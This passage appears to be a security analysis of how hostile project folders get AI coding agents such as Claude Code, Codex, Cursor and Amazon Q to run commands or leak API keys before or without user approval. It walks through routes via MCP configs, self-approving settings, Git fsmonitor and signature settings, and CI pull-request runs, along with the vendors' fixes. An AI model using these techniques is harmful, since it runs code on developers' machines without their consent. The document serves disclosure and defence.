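Amazon deployed its fix on 12 May, 22 days after Wiz's report. Amazon Q now warns the developer about an untrusted MCP server, shows its command and lets the developer reject it. The flaw was in Language Servers for AWS, a component bundled with all four plugins. CIRCL's copy of the CVE record, *CVE-2026-12957 (GCVE-0-2026-12957)* (2026), lists versions before 1.65.0 as affected and lists no known exploitation. AWS tells customers to move to 1.69.0, which also fixes a flaw involving symbolic links (files that point to another path) that lead outside the trusted folder. The plugin versions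 that include 1.69.0 are 2.20 for VS Code, 4.3 for JetBrains, 2.7.4 for Eclipse and 1.94.0.0 of the toolkit for Visual Studio. The component normally updates itself when the editor reloads.

Amazon treated this as a vulnerability, but VS Code does nearly the same by design with servers in `.vscode/mcp.json`. In the same VS Code window, a developer who trusts a project may therefore be asked about a server in `.amazonq/mcp.json` but not about an identical one in `.vscode/mcp.json`. Amazon's rule is better for her because only its prompt shows her the command.

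### A project folder in place of the user's own

Codex had a flaw of a different kind. It keeps the user's personal configuration in a home folder, and the environment variable `CODEX_HOME` can give that folder's location. Many projects contain a file named `.env`, which lists environment variables for the application under development. Mill and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-61260*, a report from Check Point, found that Codex loaded this file when it started. The sequence was short:

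1. A repository's `.env` file set `CODEX_HOME` to the project's own `.codex` folder.
2. The developer ran `codex` inside the repository.
3. Codex read the project's `config.toml` as though it were the user's file.
4. Codex started the MCP servers in that file immediately, without asking for approval.

Mill and Vanunu confirmed this with commands that created a file and opened the calculator, and then with one that gave a remote machine control of the computer. The repository had in effect moved its settings from the project's scope to the user's. Limits on what a project may set don't help here, because Codex treats the file as the user's own.

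Check Point reported the flaw on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI released a fix on 20 August in version 0.23.0, which stops a `.env` file from moving `CODEX_HOME` into the project. Check Point tested the fix and found it effective. But the CVE record, reproduced by GCVE (2026), lists version 0.23.0 and earlier as affected. This is probably an error, since the record's only reference is Check Point's report. Under either account, later versions are not affected.

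The record also includes a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which assumed that an attack needs no action by the user. Amazon gave its own flaw 7.8 on the same scale, assuming that the user must act. In both cases the victim does much the same thing, opening a hostile project with the tool running, so the difference in scores reflects the scorers' assumptions more than the danger.

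Codex can still start programs from a project's `.codex/config.toml`, but only after the user has trusted the project. Codex now treats the file as project configuration, so it can ignore the file if the user declines to trust the project.

### Pull requests and build servers

In a headless run, an agent works with no person at the screen. Most such runs take place on build servers, which test each proposed change to a project. On GitHub, a workflow file in the repository lists the steps, and GitHub runs them on a temporary machine, called the runner, after an event such as a new pull request or a comment. Teams can build workflows from ready-made steps called actions. Anthropic's Claude Code Action, for example, runs Claude Code on pull requests and issues. In the usual arrangement, according to Microsoft, the agent reads the change, its description and the comments, then posts a review.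 Some teams also let it edit files and make commits.

A code-review agent routinely opens strangers' work in an environment that holds secrets, such as the API key for its model and a token that lets it write to the repository. Anthropic documents the workspace trust dialog for interactive sessions only. When a script starts a session, Claude Code shows no dialog and treats the session as trusted.

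NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains how this went wrong in Claude Code Action before version 1.0.74:

1. An outside contributor opened a pull request containing a `.mcp.json` file.
2. A user with sufficient rights invoked the action on that pull request, or the workflow did so automatically.
3. The action checked out the contributor's branch, so Claude Code's working folder now held the contributor's files.
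4. The action turned on `enableAllProjectMcpServers`, a setting that approves every server in the project's `.mcp.json`.
5. Claude Code started the contributor's server on the runner, where it could read the workflow's secrets.

Anthropic's action supplied the approval for the pull request's server, so the pull request did not need to contain one. Automatic approval makes sense for a team's own branches, because per-server approval otherwise requires a person, and without one the team's database or browser tools would never start. The error was to extend automatic approval to files from people the team had not vetted.

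The security company Tenable reported the flaw on 12 February 2026. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) records that an automated reply the next day classed it as a configuration issue. After Tenable objected, Anthropic reopened the report the same day, rated it low and later medium, and confirmed on 24 March that it had released a fix. The published score is 5.3. Tenable lists 1.0.78 as the fixed version, but Anthropic's advisory lists 1.0.74. Miggo, another security company, compared the source code and found the change between 1.0.73 and 1.0.74.

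Since that version, the action deletes `.mcp.json` and the `.claude/` folder from the checkout and restores both from the base branch, the one the pull request would change, before Claude Code starts. A contributor can still propose a new server in a pull request, but the server does not start during the review of that pull request.

*TrustFall*, a May 2026 report, deals mainly with the prompts interactive users see, but it also includes a demonstration on a build server. Adversa AI used its own test repository, added a made-up secret to the runner's environment and ran Claude Code against a prepared `.mcp.json`. Seconds after the workflow started, and without anyone pressing a key, the MCP server defined in that file had sent the runner's entire environment, including the secret, to an address the researchers controlled.

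Anthropic had released its fix six weeks before the report appeared, and Adversa AI does not name the version of the action it ran. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence about how the current action handles pull requests, but good evidence about the general setup in which Claude Code runs unattended, all servers are pre-approved and the working folder comes from an unreviewed branch. A team can recreate that setup with its own script or with `claude-code-base-action`, a lower-level version of the action. Anthropic's *Security* guide to the action warns that this version neither restores configuration from the base branch nor checks who triggered the run.

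The fix also doesn't cover scripts outside the restored paths. Suppose the base branch already contains the `project-notes` server, whose entry runs `tools/notes_server.py`. The action restores the entry but not the script, so a contributor who leaves `.mcp.json` alone and edits the script could still have the edited version run. For workflows that run with the base repository's secrets, Anthropic's guide recommends checking out the base branch at the top of the workspace, placing the contributor's files in a subfolder and giving Claude Code access to that subfolder. This avoids the problem because the server's script then comes from the base branch too.

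Restricting who can start the action gives only limited protection. By default, only users with write access can trigger it, and Anthropic warns against relaxing this. But an attacker without write access can open a pull request and wait for a maintainer to request a review, which starts the action.

OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's advisory, states that workflows that refer to the action by a moving label such as `v1` received the fix automatically, while those pinned to an old version had to update. Adversa AI recommends pinning the action to an exact commit. Pinning protects a team if someone takes over the action and publishes a malicious release, but it would also have kept the flawed version in place until somebody changed the pin.

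### Where GitHub draws its own line

GitHub has dealt with the same problem since before coding agents existed, because running a pull request's tests can also mean running a stranger's code. For an ordinary `pull_request` event from a fork (a contributor's own copy of the repository), GitHub gives the run a read-only token and withholds other secrets, so the contributor's code can run but has little to steal. A `pull_request_target` event instead provides secrets and a token that can write, which is safe as long as the workflow runs only code from the default branch.

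An agent needs at least a key for its model, so it can't work in a run without secrets. It also needs to see the contributor's files, which makes a run with secrets dangerous. The need for a key probably pushes teams towards the privileged events.

In June 2026 GitHub changed its standard checkout action so that by default it refuses to fetch a fork's pull-request code in a `pull_request_target` run (GitHub, 2026, *Safer pull_request_target defaults for GitHub Actions checkout*). Workflow authors can opt out. The change does not cover code fetched with Git commands, code from unrelated repositories, or other events such as `issue_comment`. Tenable's example of a trigger for the Claude flaw was an `issue_comment` event, so the new default would not have blocked it.

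### Who can consent for an unattended run

When no one can answer the trust prompt, an agent has to act as if the answer were either yes or no. In sessions that a script starts, Claude Code acts as if it were yes. Whoever wrote the script chose to run an agent in that folder, the build server will often run the project's tests anyway, and a team that has set up MCP servers expects them to work. These arguments for acting as if it were yes are reasonable for a branch that colleagues have already reviewed.

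Approval from a workflow's author doesn't justify skipping the trust dialog for pull requests from outside contributors. The author gives that approval once, perhaps months before a given pull request exists, and can't have judged files that nobody had written. Running the agent also isn't comparable to running a stranger's tests, because GitHub runs those tests without secrets and the agent runs with them. Adversa AI adds that Anthropic treats the trust dialog as the security boundary for all project configuration, so a run without the dialog lacks that boundary. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism in its fix, which replaces the contributor's configuration instead of trusting it.

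If the default were no, the agent would start but ignore the project's configuration. Codex and Gemini CLI work this way in untrusted folders. Codex records trust in the user's configuration file, so a new runner has no record for the folder unless the workflow supplies one. If Codex applies its ordinary rule there, the project's servers stay off. Gemini CLI's folder trust is off by default, and a build server that leaves it off gets no protection from it. Mill and Vanunu warned that where build agents ran Codex on checked-out code, a compromise through the `CODEX_HOME` flaw could spread into the built software and the systems that deploy it.

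Cursor's terminal agent has a `--trust` option that works only in headless mode, according to a reply in *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a thread on Cursor's forum. A script's author can use it to declare the folder trusted, and anyone who reads the script can see that. But the option covers whatever the folder contains when the script runs, so in a workflow for pull requests it would approve every future contributor's changes in advance.

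The best default for outside contributions is therefore to leave the project's configuration off and let the workflow's author turn on particular servers from a branch the team has reviewed. Adversa AI recommends keeping Claude Code away from untrusted pull requests altogether and running it only after a merge, on runners without production credentials. That is safer, but it gives up the review before merging, which is why many teams installed the agent. Using the base branch's configuration is less restrictive. The agent can still review pull requests, but it can't use a server that a contributor proposes until a maintainer merges it, which gives a person time to read the command first.

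## Code that runs before the user has answered

Pre-trust execution means running code chosen by the project before the user has answered the trust prompt. Vendors have fixed cases of it since 2021, but new ones keep turning up because editors and agents collect information about a project as soon as it opens. Editors show the branch name and mark changed files, and agents pass the same information to the model. Both usually get it by running Git, which can start other programs.

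### How a request for the project's status starts a program

Git combines settings from a system-wide file, the user's own file and the file `.git/config` inside the repository. If they disagree, the repository's value wins. Most settings start nothing, but some name a program for Git to run. One of these, `core.fsmonitor`, makes Git faster in large projects. Without it, Git checks every file for changes. With it, Git first runs a helper that lists the files that may have changed. A `.git/config` file could contain these lines:

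```ini
[core]
    fsmonitor = ./tools/list-changed-files
```

Suppose the helper also writes the time to `started.txt`, as the notes server did in the earlier example. Whenever someone types `git status` in this folder, or a program runs it in the background, Git starts the helper and `started.txt` appears.

In a March 2022 security advisory, *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, Steven found that `git add`, `git commit` and `git checkout` also start the helper set in `core.fsmonitor`. If the helper fails, Git assumes that any file may have changed and carries on, so the user sees a normal result. Steven considered this setting more useful to an attacker than Git's hook scripts, which run only at certain moments, such as a commit, and on many systems must be marked as executable.

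`git clone` does not copy the sender's `.git/config`, so the attacker normally has to deliver the project as files, for example in a zip or on a shared drive.

Steven also described an exception for bare repositories, which servers usually store. A bare repository has no working folder, and its configuration is not inside a directory named `.git`. Git refuses to store a `.git` directory inside another repository, but it accepts a bare repository in a subfolder, so cloning the project also copies the bare repository's configuration. Running `git status` inside that subfolder starts the attacker's helper, although running it at the top of the project is safe.

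Since version 2.38.0, released in October 2022, Git will not use a buried repository that it merely comes across if the user sets `safe.bareRepository` to `explicit`. The setting is off by default and does not protect against archives. *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, a post from grith, a company that sells a monitoring tool for agents, reports a small test on Git 2.43.0. In an ordinary repository with a hostile `.git/config`, `git status` ran the planted command whether or not the setting was on. It did not run the command when the tester blanked `core.fsmonitor` on the command line, which overrides the repository's file.

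### Editors put Git behind the trust prompt

In 2021 Sonar, a company that makes code-checking tools, found the same weakness independently of Steven. Its researchers recorded which programs VS Code started and saw Git run several times, once as `git status`, before the Workspace Trust prompt appeared. VS Code's own Git extension had declared full support for untrusted folders (the value `true`). In Sonar's demonstration, the calculator started when a developer unpacked an archive and opened it.

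Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2021-43891 and fixed it that December in version 1.63.1 by keeping the Git extension off until the user trusts the folder. JetBrains made a similar fix in version 2021.3.1 of its editors. Sonar lists the JetBrains flaw as CVE-2022-24346, while Steven lists it as CVE-2022-24345. GitHub decided not to fix its Atom editor. Steven found that in Visual Studio 2019, Microsoft's larger development environment, the code could run even after a user had read a warning and chosen not to open the project.

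The command shell fish needed a different fix because a shell has no trust prompt. Many shells call Git to show the current branch beside the cursor, so moving into a malicious folder could run the helper program named in its `core.fsmonitor` setting. In March 2022, the fish developers made the shell override that setting whenever it calls Git itself.

Both fixes that agent vendors now use therefore existed by early 2022. Sonar preferred not to run Git until the user had trusted the folder, because it thought a reliable list of safe settings would be very hard to compile. The Git maintainers regarded commands in `.git/config` as a feature and told Sonar that dangerous ones would always exist. In their view, a program that runs Git in an untrusted folder has to protect itself.

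Microsoft's fix did not automatically protect products that reuse its Git extension. Theia can load that extension, but up to version 1.69.0 it ran Git as soon as a folder opened, even if the user had not trusted the folder. According to the request for a CVE number, Eclipse Foundation's *[Eclipse Theia] Arbitrary code execution via untrusted git repository configuration*, an ordinary clone could carry the attack if it had a bare repository buried inside it. Since version 1.70.0, when a folder is untrusted, Theia has not loaded extensions that declare `false`, including the Git extension.

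### Claude Code and the second route

Sonar returned to the subject in April 2026 with Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*. Nizry logged the files that Claude Code opened and the commands it ran before showing the trust dialog. One of the commands was `git status`, so a repository delivered as an archive could run its `core.fsmonitor` helper before the dialog appeared.

In version 2.0.34, Anthropic stopped the tool from running `git status` before the user answers. Nizry then found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before that point. One of them listed the files changed in the last thousand commits.

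Finding a setting that would exploit one of these took several attempts:

1. Nizry first tried `core.pager`, which names a program for displaying long output. Git started no pager, because Claude Code was capturing the output itself and no terminal was attached.
2. He then considered settings that run an outside program to compare files. They had no effect, because Claude Code asked only for file names and had not allowed external comparison programs.
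3. He finally used `log.showSignature`, which makes Git check the digital signatures on commits when it prints the history. Git passes that job to a separate program, and another setting, `gpg.program`, says which one. In a repository with at least one signed commit, Claude Code's request for the history started a program of the repository's choosing.

Neither the setting that turns on signature checks nor the request for a list of file names looks like a way to start a program, so someone compiling a list of dangerous settings could easily miss the combination.

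Nizry also found two routes that did not involve Git. Claude Code read the project's `.claude/settings.json` at startup, before showing the dialog. The `apiKeyHelper` setting names a script that supplies the user's API key, and Claude Code ran that script immediately. A hook in the same file could also run before the user answered. These routes exposed more people than the Git ones, since `.claude/settings.json` arrives with any clone. Anthropic had fixed all of them by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71, by delaying the risky steps until the user had answered.

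### An API key that left before the answer

A project can also do harm before the user answers the trust dialog, even if it doesn't start any program. Donenfeld and Vanunu found such a case while studying Claude Code's traffic. They set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` in the project's settings to route requests through a recording proxy on their own machine. Before they could respond to the dialog, Claude Code sent several requests to set up the session. These included file names from the repository and recent commit messages, and each request carried the user's full API key in plaintext.

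An attacker could put the address of their own server in a repository's configuration file and wait for someone to clone the repository and start Claude Code in it. The victim did not have to accept anything.

Such a key can expose a team's files as well as the victim's account balance. Anthropic lets teams keep shared files in an online workspace, and every key that belongs to the workspace can access them. The service blocks downloads of files that users uploaded but allows downloads of files that the model created. Donenfeld and Vanunu asked the model to copy an uploaded file and then downloaded the copy.

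Check Point reported the problem on 28 October 2025. Anthropic fixed it two months later and published it as CVE-2026-21852 in January 2026. Claude Code now makes no network requests until the user has trusted the folder. CVE-2025-59536, which Check Point found earlier, also took effect before the user answered, but in that case the project's configuration approved its own servers.

### GitSpawn: eight findings in seven agents

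On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security published eight findings in seven agents under the name GitSpawn. In each finding, an agent ran Git in the background, and Git started a program specified by a setting in `.git/config`. Typical calls were `git status` and `git diff --name-only HEAD`. All of Manifold's demonstrations used a zip file.

*The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the command ran at different points in different agents. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it ran before the user had accepted the trust prompt. In Qwen Code it ran before the user had logged in, and in Grok Build it ran at the first keystroke. In goose, the trigger was the `goose review` command, which called Git to get the changes for review before it contacted a model. OSV's public record of the goose flaw, *CVE-2026-72718* (2026), notes that goose's tool permissions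 did not cover this call to Git.

In *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, paddo (2026) recounts from Manifold's post that vendors responded very differently. Vendors marked five of the eight reports as duplicates, so other people had found the same vulnerabilities.

| Agent | Vendor's response | Status on 1 September 2026 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code, `core.fsmonitor` | Closed as a duplicate of a report made the same day | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
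| Claude Code, `claude ultrareview` | Closed as a duplicate of an internal ticket | Open in 2.1.252 |
| Codex | Three CVEs | Fixed in command-line version 0.131.0 and in the desktop app |
| Cursor's terminal agent | Closed as a duplicate | Fixed, with no advisory that paddo could find |
| goose | Acknowledged, CVE-2026-72718 | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Qwen Code | Accepted by Alibaba | Open in 0.22.3 |
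| Grok Build | Closed as a duplicate of a report that xAI had dismissed as "informative" | Open in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | No response after six contacts, CVE-2026-71963 | Open in 0.21.0 |

Later versions of the last three may have fixed the vulnerability. Repeating the test paddo ran on Claude Code 2.1.259 would be a harmless way to check. He created a new repository, pointed `core.fsmonitor` at a script that only adds the time to a file, and started the agent there. The file stayed empty. Running `git status` in the same folder did run the script, so the setup worked.

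It is less clear whether Claude Code's second path has been fixed. `claude ultrareview` is a paid review that runs on Anthropic's servers, and Manifold found that starting it ran a command from the repository before the trust prompt appeared. This path used a different setting, which Manifold has not named. On 28 September, Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) still described the path as unresolved and recommended version 2.1.265 or later. grith searched the program files of versions 2.1.263, 2.1.265 and 2.1.266 and found text that blanks `core.fsmonitor`, disables Git's hook scripts and sets `safe.bareRepository`. It took this as a sign that Anthropic had added the protection after 2.1.252. But Manifold said the second path used a setting that the review command did not remove, so the presence of three known overrides proves little about it. paddo found no mention of Git in Anthropic's release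 notes from version 2.1.196 up to early September, so they don't settle the question either.

OpenAI published its three CVEs on the same day as GitSpawn:

- OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) reproduces the record for `core.fsmonitor`, which affected both the command-line program and the desktop app. The helper ran outside Codex's sandbox, without an approval prompt and with the user's full privileges.
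- OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) covers `core.hooksPath` in the desktop app. This setting tells Git where to look for hook scripts, so a repository could point it at a folder of its own.
- OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) covers `attr.tree` in the desktop app, combined with a filter, a program that Git runs to convert a file's contents. Opening the folder was enough, and Codex showed no trust prompt first.

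All three fixes are in desktop version 26.519.22136 for macOS and 26.519.21041 for Windows. The third flaw has a severity score of 9.8, compared with 7.3 for the other two. But as with the `CODEX_HOME` flaw, the higher score assumes no action by the user.

Contestants at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition, had found two of these flaws independently of Manifold. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) credits Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs with the `attr.tree` flaw and dates the report to 2 June. A companion advisory gives the same date for `core.hooksPath`. As of 9 September, Heaton knew of no attack that had used any of the GitSpawn findings.

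A developer who receives a project as an archive can protect herself by checking `.git/config` in a plain text viewer for any setting that names a program before she opens the folder in anything else. Heaton also recommends switching off `core.fsmonitor` in the user's own Git configuration but, as Digital Matters points out, this doesn't protect her because the repository's value overrides the user's.

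### Waiting for trust or removing dangerous settings

The first fix is to run nothing that the project can influence until the user has answered. Microsoft chose this in 2021. The second is to keep running Git early but override the dangerous settings each time. The fish shell did this in 2022, and Claude Code now does it for at least some of its calls. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports that Manifold recommends that companies that make agents apply the second fix to every background call.

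Cursor's terminal agent can work in a separate copy of the project, called a worktree, where it runs a setup command by default. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Manifold discovered in July 2026 that this command came from a file included in an ordinary clone of the repository, and that it ran before the trust prompt. Within three days, Cursor changed the agent to run the command only after the user accepts the prompt. It then closed the report as having no security impact, partly because the victim must open an attacker's repository. The command still runs outside Cursor's sandbox, even if the user has turned the sandbox on.

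The other case tests the second repair directly. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) examines a desktop Git program for developers who work with AI assistants. The program's developers already blocked four ways for Git to start programs, two on every call and two when it displayed changes. They had not blocked the `clean` filter, as they noted in a code comment. Git runs this filter to prepare a file's contents for comparison, so viewing the changes to one file started the attacker's program twice, once for each side of the comparison.

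The table applies each repair, assuming that the vendor carries it out fully, to the whole sequence.

| Finding | Nothing runs before trust | Dangerous settings removed at each Git call |
| :- | :- | :- |
| VS Code, 2021: `core.fsmonitor` | Stops it (Microsoft's fix) | Stops it |
| Claude Code before 2.0.34: `core.fsmonitor` | Stops it | Stops it |
| Claude Code 2.0.50: signature check | Stops it | Only if the list includes it |
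| Claude Code before 2.0.71: `apiKeyHelper` and hooks | Stops it (Anthropic's fix) | No effect |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852: API address | Stops it if network requests wait too (Anthropic's fix) | No effect |
| Claude Code 2.1.193: `core.fsmonitor` again | Stops it | Stops it |
| Claude Code, `ultrareview` | Stops it | Failed, because the setting was not on the list |
| Codex desktop: `core.hooksPath`, `attr.tree` | Stops it, but needs a prompt that did not exist | Only if the list covers both, and filters too |
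| Cursor worktree setup | Stops it (Cursor's fix) | No effect |
| DeepSeek-Reasonix: `clean` filter | No effect in a trusted folder | Failed, because the filter was not on the list |

Waiting for the user's answer works better than overriding Git's settings because it doesn't depend on knowing how an attack works. It also covers attacks that don't involve those settings. For example, The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cursor on Windows ran a planted `git.exe` when it called `git rev-parse --show-toplevel`. VS Code had run the same command before its trust prompt in 2021. Overriding Git's settings doesn't help against this attack because the planted program isn't Git.

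Vendors have not consistently waited for the user's answer before running code. Anthropic's first fix delayed one Git command but left five others running early. After the second fix, Manifold found that the early Git call had returned in version 2.1.193. `claude ultrareview`, which also arrived after Sonar's findings, in version 2.1.111, added another early call. Any feature that runs at startup can reintroduce the vulnerability, and whoever adds it may not know about the earlier reports.

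A vendor can test for code that runs before the user has answered fairly easily and without special knowledge of Git. Before each release, it can open an unfamiliar project, leave the trust prompt unanswered, and record every program that starts and every network request. Any program or request that depends on the project is a mistake. Sonar and Check Point found the flaws they reported in much this way.

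Removing settings is much harder to check, because the tester has to know every setting that can start a program and which Git commands respond to it. A developer on Git's mailing list warned in 2017 that anyone who marked unsafe options one by one would probably miss some, or add a new one incorrectly. Filters make a complete list impossible, because the attacker chooses the filter's name. The file `.gitattributes` assigns files to a named filter, and `.git/config` sets the program that the filter runs. GitLab therefore tells developers to look up every filter name that a repository uses and override each one, or to avoid the Git functions that run filters.

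Until the user answers, the editor can't show which branch she is on or which files have changed, and the agent can't pass those facts to the model. Sonar thought VS Code had run Git so early in order to show this information immediately. Waiting is only a small inconvenience with a terminal agent, which has little to do before the user answers anyway.

The rule is more limiting in products such as Codex, Gemini CLI and IBM Bob, which keep working after the user declines to trust a folder. A product that follows the rule strictly can never run Git in an untrusted folder, so its agent can't easily tell a cautious reviewer what a branch changes. If the product does run Git there, it has to remove the dangerous settings.

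Waiting for the user's answer also gives no protection in a headless run of Claude Code, because there is no prompt to answer. GitLab mentions build-server caches as one way for a hostile `.git/config` to reach such a run. There is also no prompt for an archive that a developer unpacks inside a folder she already trusts. paddo ran his test headless, so the empty file is good evidence that removing settings helps in headless sessions, but it doesn't show what Claude Code runs before the dialog in an ordinary session.

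Removing settings mainly harms projects that use them properly. A large project loses the speed that `core.fsmonitor` was meant to provide, at least when the agent calls Git. Disabling filters can make Git report wrong differences in projects that need them, such as those that store large files with Git LFS. The vendor also has to maintain these protections indefinitely, because every new Git setting and every new call to Git needs another check.

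The evidence favours waiting for the user's answer as the main rule, with the overrides as a second layer for headless runs and for folders the user has refused to trust. The overrides add less once the user has accepted, because a trusted project can run hooks or, as Datadog Security Labs showed with `PATH`, replace Git itself.

A vendor can also avoid the problem by relying on Git for fewer tasks. GitLab suggests reading the stored contents of files with `git cat-file` and computing the differences in the agent itself. Sonar noted in 2022 that independent implementations of Git, such as the Java library JGit, may not support `core.fsmonitor`. This takes more programming and may be slower in large projects, but code that never starts the helper doesn't need a list of the settings that could name one.

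## Projects that approve their own tools, and prompts that do not say so

Making an agent wait for the user's answer protects users only if they answer themselves and understand what their answer permits. Claude Code is the best-documented case in which both conditions failed. Starting in July 2025, researchers found several ways a project could answer Claude Code's questions about that project in the user's place. Anthropic also rewrote the trust prompt more than once, and one rewrite removed a warning that Anthropic had added to fix a vulnerability.

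### A prompt that mentioned permission

Donenfeld and Vanunu started with hooks, which Anthropic had recently added to Claude Code. In a test project they wrote a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session, and then ran `claude` in the folder. Claude Code displayed its trust prompt, a question about whether they trusted the files there, with a note that it might execute some of them "with your permission". They expected a second prompt, because Claude Code required explicit confirmation before the model could run a shell command. Instead, the calculator opened as soon as they chose "Yes, proceed". The session then showed no sign that a command from the repository had run. A hook that gave a remote machine control of the computer also worked.

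The phrase was accurate for commands the model runs but wrong for hooks, which Claude Code runs without consulting the model or the user. It was most likely to mislead careful readers, because only someone who had read the prompt would expect to be asked again.

Check Point reported the problem on 21 July 2025. Anthropic worked on the fix with the researchers and released the final version on 26 August. The fix was a fuller warning, and hooks still ran without further confirmation once the user had accepted it. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's advisory, attributes the flaw to a startup warning that did not properly explain that accepting it would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without asking again. The advisory gives 1.0.87 as the fixed version, and GitLab lists a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

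Anthropic therefore treated the prompt's unclear wording as a vulnerability in itself. No code had run before the user answered, and the only fault was that the text did not make clear what the answer would permit. Anthropic rejected a similar complaint the following spring.

### Servers approved by the project that defines them

The new warning mentioned that commands in `.mcp.json` might run. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought it would make users much harder to fool, so they looked for a way to start a server without the user's consent. They found two settings in Claude Code's documentation: `enableAllProjectMcpServers`, which Claude Code Action turned on for pull requests, and `enabledMcpjsonServers`, which approves only the servers listed in it. Either setting could go in a project's own `.claude/settings.json`.

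Both settings are useful to teams. An older version of Anthropic's security guide described the list of allowed servers as part of the settings that engineers check into source control. That design makes sense when the team owns the repository, but in a stranger's repository it lets the person who wrote the server also approve it. Such a setting is a self-approval, a project setting that takes the place of the user's answer to a question about the same project.

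In the earlier `project-notes` example, the developer accepted the trust prompt and then approved the server separately. Suppose the repository also contained this `.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "enabledMcpjsonServers": ["project-notes"]
}
```

Claude Code would then skip the separate question about `project-notes`. Before version 1.0.111, it also started the server without waiting for the user to answer the trust prompt. When Donenfeld and Vanunu tried this with a server whose command opened the calculator, the calculator appeared on top of the unanswered trust prompt.

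GCVE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), a copy of the public record, describes a bug that let a project's code run before the user had accepted the startup dialog, and gives it a severity score of 8.7. Check Point reported the bug on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September. CISA recorded no known exploitation on the day Anthropic published the CVE.

The record describes when the server started but not who approved it, and the fix likewise changed only the timing. According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, servers can no longer start before the user approves, even if the project contains either setting. That could mean the user must approve each server or only accept the trust prompt. Adversa AI's later tests showed that once the user accepted the trust prompt, Claude Code honoured the project's own approvals as before.

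A bug could also cause the separate question about each server to be skipped. Claude Code Changelog's *v2.1.69* (March 2026) lists a fix for one that silently enabled every `.mcp.json` server on the first run. Some users of earlier versions may therefore never have seen the question, even in projects that did not approve their own servers.

### A permission mode and a borrowed folder

In two other cases the project prevented the trust prompt from appearing at all.

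Claude Code's permission modes control when the user has to approve the agent's actions. The `bypassPermissions` mode skips permission prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments such as virtual machines. The `permissions.defaultMode` setting determines the mode a session starts in. OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) explains that Claude Code determined the mode before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. The project's settings file was one of the places it looked for the mode. A repository that set the mode to `bypassPermissions` could therefore open without a trust prompt, in a session where the agent needed no approval to act.

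Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-33068, in version 2.1.53. Skipping the prompt may have been reasonable if the user had chosen that mode, but the agent wrongly skipped it without checking where the setting came from.

The other case, CVE-2026-40068, involved Git worktrees, which are separate working copies of one repository. Git uses a file named `commondir` to record where the shared repository data is. Claude Code records trust for the main checkout so that developers don't have to approve each worktree separately. According to the security company Rapid7, Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 relied on `commondir` without checking its contents. An attacker could point the file at a folder that the victim had already trusted, and Claude Code would then skip the prompt and immediately run the hooks in the attacker's `.claude/settings.json`. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.84.

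The attacker had to know or guess the path of a trusted folder. The score of 7.7 that Mondoo, another security company, lists with the advisory reflects that condition. A path in a home directory normally includes the user's account name, which a stranger may not know. Guessing is probably easier at a company where everyone keeps the main project in the same place, or in development containers with standard paths.

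In both cases Claude Code used a file from the project to decide whether to ask if the user trusted that project. Checking the user's own trust records before reading the project's settings fixes the permission mode problem. Worktrees are harder because skipping the prompt depends on treating two folders as part of the same repository. A safe check needs a record that the new project's author can't edit, such as the trusted repository's list of its worktrees.

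### One yes for the whole project

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had fixed each of these flaws, and Claude Code showed its trust prompt before starting a project's servers. In *TrustFall*, Rony Utevsky of Adversa AI tested version 2.1.129 with a repository that needed only two small files, a `.mcp.json` that defined a server and a `.claude/settings.json` that approved it.

1. The developer clones the repository and runs `claude`.
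2. The trust prompt appears with "Yes, I trust this folder" already selected.
3. She presses Enter.
4. Claude Code reads both files and starts the server without asking about it.
5. The session opens as usual, with nothing on the screen to show that the server is running.

A short program can fit into the `args` field of the `.mcp.json` entry, so someone who searched the repository only for unfamiliar code files would miss it.

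Adversa AI also describes a slower route through `permissions.allow`. A project can list a server's tool there, and the model can then call that tool without a permission prompt. This route is less certain because the tool runs only if the model calls it.

Claude Code's trust prompt became less informative in version 2.1. The earlier prompt warned that `.mcp.json` could run code and offered three choices: trust everything, trust the folder but keep its MCP servers off, or refuse. Anthropic replaced it with a "Quick safety check" that asks whether the user created the project or trusts it, and says that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". The new prompt does not mention MCP and no longer offers the choice to continue without the project's servers.

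Losing that choice matters more than losing the warning. A developer who wanted the agent but not the servers could previously choose that in one step. Under the shorter prompt, she has to know that the project contains servers, find out whether the project approves its own servers, and switch them off somewhere else before she accepts.

Adversa AI also objects to the word "here", because it suggests that the permission stops at the project folder, when an MCP server can read anything the user can. The word fits Claude Code's own file tools fairly well, since in Manual mode they ask before reading or writing outside the folder, but it is misleading about any separate program that the project starts.

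### Four prompts compared

After Anthropic responded to its report, Adversa AI ran the same test on three other command-line agents: Gemini CLI, Cursor's terminal agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In all four, accepting the folder prompt was enough to start the project's MCP servers, and the prompt had the option to accept selected by default.

| Agent | Prompt mentions MCP | Prompt lists the project's servers | Answer already selected |
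| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code 2.1.129 | No | No | Yes |
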